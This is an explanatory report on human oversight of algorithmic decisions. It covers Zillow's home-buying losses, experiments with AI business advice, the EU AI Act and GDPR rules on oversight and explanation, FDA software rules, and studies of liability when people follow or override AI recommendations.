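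### Zillow's house-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, started Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy houses, renovate them and sell them. Zillow already published software estimates of home values, and from February 2021 it used these as initial cash offers for some homes. It assessed each home before making a final offer. To make money, it had to predict what a house would sell for months later.

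Zillow Group (2021) announced in November 2021 that it would close its home-buying business. It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for. The division's total loss before tax was $422 million.

Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought. It had paused new contracts in October, but slow feedback was still expensive because the company had to complete purchases it had already agreed to, at prices it by then knew were too high.

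Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the closure of its home-flipping division on the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Two weeks earlier, Zillow had blamed its pause in buying homes on a backlog of renovations and shortages of labour and supplies, according to Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff*. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that the business needed too much capital.

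The backlog and the forecasting problem probably made each other worse, since the longer a house takes to renovate, the further ahead its price must be forecast. Suppose prices have been rising by 1.5% a month and the software projects that rate forward. It will forecast that a $400,000 house will sell for about $424,500 in four months. If prices stop rising, a buyer who relied on that forecast may have overpaid by more than $20,000.

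A company that uses an unbiased algorithm to price its offers for houses can also lose money, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose ten houses are each worth $400,000, and the software values five at $380,000 and five at $420,000, so its errors average zero. If the company offers these amounts and owners accept only offers above what their house is worth, it buys the five overvalued houses and loses $20,000 on each. Testing the software on all ten houses would not reveal this problem.

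Managers may have added to the losses. That November, people familiar with the business told The Wall Street Journal that Zillow, trying to catch up with a competitor, had raised its offers to win more homes and restricted its pricing experts' ability to change the algorithm's prices. Zillow's accounts show that its revenue from home sales did grow rapidly, from $186 million to $1.17 billion in a year. If the Journal's sources are right, managers deliberately chose part of the overpayment, and it would be misleading to call that a failure of the algorithm.

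The restriction on staff removed a useful check, because an expert might notice that a house backs onto a motorway. But experts who know a neighbourhood well cannot necessarily predict when a national boom will end, so they might have caught the errors on unusual houses and still missed the general error. The turn in the market is also an incomplete explanation, because Opendoor, the largest house-buying company, faced the same slowdown in 2021 and carried on, though it lost heavily when the market fell further in 2022.

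To separate these causes, an investigator would need to know the software's estimate for each house, any amount that managers added, the price an expert would have set, and the eventual sale price.

### Managers forecasting Nvidia's share price

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment, published in Harvard Business Review, that tested how a chatbot affects business forecasts. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, which makes computer chips for AI, and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT on their own, and everyone made a second forecast.

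| | After ChatGPT | After talking to colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | up $5.11 | down $2.20 |
| Accuracy compared with first forecast | worse | better |
| Forecasts with decimals | more common | less common |

The researchers treated a forecast with decimals, such as $142.37, as a sign of overconfidence. This is a weak measure because people may have copied the number from ChatGPT. It would be better to ask people for a range they were 90% sure would contain the price, then count how often it did.

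The change in forecasts is good evidence that the two kinds of consultation had different effects, because participants were randomly assigned to them. The accuracy result is much weaker, because all 300 participants forecast the same price on the same date. If both groups' first forecasts averaged $140, the second forecasts would average $145.11 for the ChatGPT users and $137.80 for the people who talked to colleagues. The colleague group would then look more accurate if Nvidia ended the month at $135, but the ChatGPT group would if it ended at $150. Fixing this would require forecasts for more stocks and more months rather than more participants.

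Research on more stocks suggests that the optimism was not due to chance. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models expect recent trends to continue, although individual stocks' returns tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their confidence intervals too narrow. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), better prompts reduced the bias only modestly, even though the models could explain the biases. These tests measured the models' own forecasts, not how people change theirs after reading them, so they only partly support the Nvidia result.

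Çelebi lists several possible reasons for the difference between the groups. ChatGPT's detailed answers may have impressed people, while people in the discussions may have avoided extreme forecasts for fear of looking naive. The version of ChatGPT used also lacked current market data. The experiment did not separate these explanations, nor did it test the recommended remedy of consulting an AI first and then debating its answer with colleagues. That could work, but colleagues who have all consulted the same chatbot may share the same error.

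### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Running a business involves vaguer problems than forecasting a share price, which has a right answer after a month. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI advice on such problems in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. In 2023 they recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses such as farms, clothes shops and food stalls. They gave 322 of them a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 owners received links to business training guides. The researchers warned the assistant's users that some advice might be wrong, and surveyed everyone's revenues and profits before and afterwards.

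On average, access to the assistant made no detectable difference. But businesses that had been performing below the median beforehand did nearly 10% worse with it, and those above the median did about 15% better, according to the researchers' article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 respectively after correction for testing several effects at once.

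Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the researchers attribute the difference between them to which suggestions the owners chose to follow. Weaker owners more often followed generic advice to cut prices or advertise. Stronger owners picked ideas that fitted their business. For example, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

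The appendix by Otis and colleagues complicates this explanation. Without the assistant, about 41% of the weaker owners and 55% of the stronger ones mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business. The assistant raised the weaker owners' share by about 12 percentage points, which brought it close to the stronger owners' share. Discounts and advertising therefore can't be bad for everyone. Perhaps a shop with healthy margins can afford a discount that would make a shop barely covering its costs lose money, or perhaps the weaker owners carried out the same ideas less well.

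Either way, rating the quality of the advice would not have revealed the harm. Suppose one of a chatbot's five suggestions would raise profits by 15%, two would do nothing and two would lower profits by 5%. The average effect is a 1% gain, but an owner who recognises the best idea gains 15%, while one who chooses a familiar-looking discount loses 5%. This fits the laboratory finding that people who are good at a task tend to be better at judging when to follow a machine.

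Owners reported their own results for only a few months, so the experiment can't show whether some price cuts won customers who became profitable later. GPT-4 is an old model, and the assistant had only the information owners typed. A newer model with access to a shop's accounts might leave out discounts the shop can't afford. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence for adding human coaches. The assistant costs only a few dollars per person, so it might be cheaper than conventional business training even with some coaching.

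### When the recipient also asks a personal AI

Companies often give their staff recommendations from an official system, and the staff may then ask their own chatbot. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models how this affects the official advice. Its main assumption is that the adviser can predict what the personal AI will answer, for instance by asking the same chatbot, but doesn't know whether the recipient will consult it. In the model, the recipient takes a weighted average of her own first judgement and whatever advice she has, much as in the laboratory experiments on weight on advice.

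Suppose head office wants a shop manager to order 1,000 coats, which is also her own first guess. Her chatbot would say 1,200. She gives equal weight to each opinion she has. The model then gives these results:

| How often she asks the chatbot | Best recommendation for head office | Her order if she doesn't ask | Her order if she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Half the time | 938 | 969 | 1,046 |
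| Always | 800 | – | 1,000 |

If she always asks the chatbot, head office can recommend 800 to offset the chatbot's 1,200, and she orders the amount head office wants. If she asks only half the time, no single recommendation works in both cases, so some orders will be too low or too high.

In general, let p be the probability that she consults the personal AI. Let t be the weight she then gives it, divided by the combined weight of the official advice and her own judgement. Let g be the gap between the AI's answer and the decision that the adviser wants. The smallest average squared error that the adviser can achieve is:

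L = g² × p(1 − p)t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

The error is zero when p is 0 or 1, and it grows as people trust their own AI more. In the coat example, where t is 0.5, the error is largest when she consults the chatbot 60% of the time. The official advice therefore loses most of its value when use of personal AI is common but not universal.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 participants from a university course. When people saw recommendations from both an official source and a personal AI, they gave their own first forecast a weight of 0.35, the official advice 0.37 and the personal AI's advice 0.28. In rounds where they had to type a code to see the personal AI's answer, 20 people never saw it and three saw it every time. Participants differed so much that a company could probably learn who consults a chatbot, which would remove some of the uncertainty in the model.

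The researchers also tried official advice that deliberately offset the personal AI's error. The average forecast error was 24.9 with this advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers calculated the offsetting advice from the correct answer, which no company has when it makes a forecast.

A company that did this would be recommending numbers it doesn't believe. If the manager ordered too few coats, the records would show that head office had told her to order 800, and she could fairly say she had been misled. If she found out, she would also stop trusting the system, which would break the model's assumption that she takes the system's recommendations at face value. Head office could more simply ask her whether she has consulted a chatbot and what it answered. In the model, knowing this before giving advice removes the error completely, and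 head office could then explain openly why it disagrees with the chatbot.

### What directors answer for

Zillow's losses hurt its shareholders and staff. The shares fell 11% on the day of the announcement and another 8% in late trading, according to ZDNet, and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce. Barton stayed on as chief executive until 2024.

Company law deliberately leaves most bad business decisions unpunished, because directors who had to pay for every failure would avoid risk. Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, generally don't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. Courts therefore examine how directors decided more than whether they were right, which makes sense when even experts can't tell whether a strategy was good.

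In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found a board grossly negligent for approving the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. Directors who approved a takeover because a chatbot recommended it, and asked nothing further, would be in a similar position. They might still not pay damages, since Delaware lets companies waive directors' personal liability for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty.

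Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute describes those experts as persons, so it is doubtful that a chatbot qualifies. A director is probably safer relying on a finance chief who used software and vouches for the result than relying on the software directly. Under Australia's Corporations Act, which is more explicit about the director's own role, reliance on advice from staff or professionals is presumed reasonable only if the director independently assessed the advice.

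Reliance can therefore excuse a director's mistake, but it is a poor excuse for failing to ask questions. In a case like Zillow's, directors could ask how the software performs when prices stop rising, who is allowed to change its offers, and how many homes the company will be committed to buying before anyone notices an error.

Judging directors by their process has a weakness, because a board paper that looks careful may now have been written by a language model. Minutes would be better evidence of the directors' care if they recorded what the directors asked, which figures somebody checked against the original data, and why the board accepted or rejected the recommendation.

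## What the law asks of the human decision-maker

Courts judge directors by how carefully they reached a decision, but company law contains few rules about using algorithms. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets out what people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems must be able to do and what their employers must give them. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, policing, migration, courts and access to essential services, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of these duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

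### Five abilities for an overseer

Article 14 first requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things an overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies them to an invented benefits officer who works with a fraud score.

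| The overseer must be able to | The benefits officer would need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | To know which households it often scores wrongly |
| Remain aware of automation bias | To remember that a high score doesn't prove fraud |
| Interpret the output correctly | To know whether 0.8 is the chance of fraud or of any mistake |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Freedom to pay a claim despite its score |
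| Intervene or stop the system safely | A way to stop it selecting more files |

The Dutch official who checked childcare claims could pay a claim whatever its score, but he could not see what had raised the score, so he probably lacked the third ability, to interpret the output correctly. Polish employment advisers formally had the fourth, to override the output, but some managers discouraged them from using it. A provider can't solve that problem through design, because it doesn't control how its customers treat their staff.

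Article 14 names automation bias, particularly for systems that give information or recommendations to a human decision-maker, but it doesn't mention the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion. The omission matters when the system is usually right. Penda's clinicians seem to have erred mostly by ignoring good advice, and a warning about over-reliance could have led them to ignore more of it.

Awareness of automation bias is also hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company has no control over an officer's caseload, even if its manual includes a warning. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective,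 or when overseers recognise their own bias.

A regulator could instead measure how many errors an officer corrects by planting wrong scores, as has been suggested for testing military target reviewers. If she corrected 20 of 40 planted scores, the estimate of d, the share of errors she corrects, would be 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.66. That is enough to distinguish her from someone who approves everything. The regulator would also have to count the correct scores she rejected. Article 14 does not require such a test.

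The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

### What the employer has to provide

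The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and report serious incidents. If they use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people, they must tell those people.

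The requirement of authority would have helped the Polish advisers, because a manager who forbids overrides can hardly claim to meet it. Workload is harder to address, because although "support" might include enough time, the article sets no maximum caseload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer could train an officer well, give her full authority, and still send her 200 files a day, or one every two and a half minutes.

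Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for some failures, since De-Arteaga and colleagues needed more than a year of displayed scores to measure the fault in Allegheny County. An automatic log may record which score appeared on the screen but not whether the officer read anything else.

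### New dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The law that amended the act, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, policing and courts | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
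| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly because European technical standards were late. The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure that staff who use AI had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now help staff develop it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require training for people who oversee high-risk systems, but only from the new dates.

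Many older tools may remain outside the act for longer. Under Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the act covers high-risk systems already in use only under certain conditions, mainly that their design later changes significantly. An organisation could therefore have a reason to keep an old tool unchanged, even when an update would improve it. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

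### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies to many of these tools. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

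The word "solely" seems to exclude decision support, since a person makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, similarly argued that its clients made the decisions in the dispute that led to the EU Court of Justice's (CJEU) judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The company told OQ her score and broadly how it calculated scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

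The court held that the score could itself be the decision. It considered the term "decision" broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay, which SCHUFA did automatically. The score affected OQ significantly because the lender drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

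The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank could not give that explanation either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA reaches a score.

The judgment treats SCHUFA's calculation of the score as the decision, so it doesn't need to examine how carefully a bank employee read the file. Barot instead describes the ruling as a finding that bank employees did not intervene meaningfully, which is not how the judgment reaches its result. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only advice at another.

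But as with the Durham police's HART tool, high agreement between people's decisions and the score doesn't by itself show that the score determined the result. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 900 of them anyway because of their income and debts, the score changed only 80 decisions. To find out how many decisions the score changed, the bank would have to let staff decide some randomly chosen applications without it, as Dane County did with bail. A court is unlikely to have such evidence, so it will probably rely on how often people follow the score.

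A score that only selects files for checking is a harder case. The Dutch fraud score did not determine the childcare award, but a court might consider delaying a poor family's payment to be a significant effect in itself.

The EDPS recommends a precaution that goes beyond the ruling, but not as a legal interpretation. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and treat the system as if it were acting alone. This would make it harder for organisations to avoid safeguards by having an employee approve every result.

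After the SCHUFA ruling, a company that produces a credit score can no longer avoid the rules on automated decisions just by leaving the final step to its customer. The ruling did not make credit scores illegal. It left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, as the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains.

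### What an explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, says that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, but the court that had to enforce the ruling wasn't sure what the company should disclose.

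The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the EU court's ruling that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help.

For example, the company could tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for two years instead of six months. If she had lived there for five years, she would see the mistake at once. A page of formulas might contain the same information without helping her. The method is limited because several changes might have reversed the result, and the company chooses which to mention.

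A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot bar access in every case that involves a trade secret. Eric Loomis had no comparable procedure in Wisconsin.

The AI Act adds another right to an explanation, which is better suited to decision support because the decision need not be based solely on a system's output. The European Commission's *Article 86* covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to AlgoSoc, this right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already give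 one.

It is unclear how useful Article 86 is before December 2027. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the EU postponed only parts of the act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed parts include the rules for classifying systems.

An officer may also find it hard to give an honest account of the system's role. She can report that she saw a score of 0.8, but she may not know how much it influenced her. Janhonen and colleagues describe clinicians who were similarly unaware of AI's influence on their errors. Recording the officer's view before she sees the score would provide better evidence of its influence.

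### The American test for medical software

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates software that advises health professionals depends partly on whether they can review its reasoning. Under a 2016 law, such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions: (1) it does not analyse medical images or signals; (2) it works with medical information; (3) it supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment; and (4) it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

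A program that recommends an antibiotic might be exempt from FDA regulation if it shows the guideline it followed and the patient's allergies and test results it used. A program that reads X-rays is not exempt, however clearly it explains its results. Software that advises patients isn't exempt either, which is one reason the FDA regulates programs that recommend insulin doses to people with diabetes.

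In guidance from 2022, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly and expected software to offer a list of options rather than one specific answer. Under revised guidance from January 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option, provided that only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible, since adding bad options to a list doesn't make a doctor's decisions safer. But someone has to judge that only one option is appropriate, and software that is wrong about the diagnosis may be wrong about that too.

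Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which must also meet other requirements, such as accuracy and good data. In the US, software can fall outside medical device regulation if a professional is able to review its advice, so she may be the main safeguard. However, the US test does not require her to actually review it. Even when review is possible, errors can still affect decisions. In a study in Pakistan, trained doctors could compare ChatGPT's advice with the facts of each case, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

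A doctor may be able to check a guideline and three test results in ten minutes, but won't have ten minutes when a patient has stopped breathing. A language model's stated reasons also may not reflect how it reached its answer, so even a doctor who checks them carefully could fail to review the actual basis for that answer.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could override the algorithm, and others required meaningful human input. Green argued that the policies rest on the mistaken assumption that people can provide the oversight required of them. The evidence he reviewed suggested that they mostly could not.

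In his view, ineffective oversight is harmful because it makes flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can defend an inaccurate algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When the decision is wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official, who is then in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone."

Green proposes requiring institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval. Before a risk score for hotline calls affected any family, for instance, a county might have to test whether its own screeners notice wrong scores.

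One could reply that Green's conclusion about people is too general, because oversight can work when staff have other evidence and real authority, as Allegheny County's screeners did. Green could answer that his proposal would allow such a tool if the county could show that its oversight worked.

Another reply is that institutions fail too. The proposal for Australia's Robodebt scheme that went to cabinet was misleading. Formal approval can legitimise a bad tool just as a human reviewer can, so it would matter who tested the tool and whether outsiders could check the tests.

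Others want to improve oversight rather than give it a smaller role. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that rules should assume overseers are fallible and make them justify, share and answer for their decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, want lawmakers to specify the human's role and to regulate the person and machine as one system. The EDPS accepts much of the criticism and warns that adding a person should not become a way to deflect accountability, but it still thinks well-designed oversight can help.

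Green's criticism partly applies to the AI Act. Under Article 14, human oversight is meant to protect against risks that remain after providers have met the other requirements, so the Act does not rely on people alone. But those requirements don't make an agency prove that its staff can catch the remaining errors, and Green's proposal is stronger on that point.

### An experiment with discriminatory advice

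The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, one of the main harms that Article 14 is supposed to reduce. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul et al., 2024) describes the experiment. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair algorithm or a discriminatory one.

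The professionals followed the discriminatory algorithm as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender when they used the fair algorithm, but their own biases still affected those choices. In later interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers needed guidance on when to override the algorithm.

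The professionals may have had little chance of noticing the problem. Suppose an algorithm chooses between an equally qualified man and woman 100 times, and picks the man 65 times. Each choice is defensible on its own. The bias appears only in the total, so a manager who fills three posts a year is unlikely to notice it.

Someone who monitors all the decisions can find this kind of bias easily, as Amsterdam did when it compared Smart Check's wrongful flags across groups. An individual reviewer is better placed to spot a wrong date or a missing document. Overseers who are told to watch for discrimination but aren't given the totals mostly can't see it.

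### Liability for following or rejecting advice

When a patient sues for negligence, an American court generally asks whether the doctor provided the care a reasonable doctor would have. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this standard to AI advice. If the AI recommends standard treatment and the doctor follows it, she is unlikely to be liable even if the patient is harmed. If it wrongly recommends an unusual treatment and she follows it, she will probably be liable for any resulting harm. If it correctly recommends an unusual treatment and she gives the standard one instead, she is probably not liable, even though the patient would have done better with the unusual one.

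On this account, the law encourages doctors to follow standard care, and to follow an AI's advice only when it agrees with standard care. That could change if using AI becomes part of standard care, because ignoring it might then count as negligence, though juries may take that view sooner.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and was being sued by the patient. The researchers randomly varied what the jurors read about AI. The table shows how many sided with the patient:

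| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors sided against a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI warning more often than against one who had used no AI, by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, jurors sided against her slightly less often than if she had used no AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

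This gives radiologists a reason to accept the AI's warnings even when they think it is wrong. In an invented example, an AI flags 1,000 scans on which a radiologist sees nothing, and 20 of those patients really have a bleed. If she always trusts her own reading, she misses 20 bleeds, and the AI's warning could be evidence against her in any resulting lawsuit. If she always defers to the AI, 980 patients get unnecessary follow-up tests, but few of them will sue. Deferring may be right for brain bleeds, which can kill quickly, but it is harder to justify when the follow-up is an operation.

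Liability seems to put less pressure on people to follow an AI when it gives the all-clear than when it raises an alarm. In the experiment, doctors who missed an abnormality did not fare significantly better when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow therefore gains little legal protection by agreeing with the AI that the scan is normal.

Information about the AI's errors can reduce the pressure. When jurors learned how often the AI's warnings were false, support for the patient in the brain-bleed case fell to about half, though the change was small in the cancer case. In a later experiment by the same group, about 75% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, but about 53% did when she had first read it without AI. Reading every scan twice would take up much of the time the software is meant to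 save.

Unlike in a real trial, the jurors in these experiments read a short description, heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case. They also judged only cases in which a doctor missed a disease, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false warning and harmed a healthy patient.

The same pressure exists outside medicine. The EDPS warns that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves right. Kentucky's judges may have followed lenient recommendations for that reason.

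Better records could make this worse. A log showing that an overseer rejected a correct warning helps investigators, but it also gives a patient's lawyer strong evidence against her. She would be better protected if the log also covered the overrides that turned out well. If a jury learned that she had rejected 200 warnings in a year and was right to reject 196 of them, it might judge the other four more leniently.
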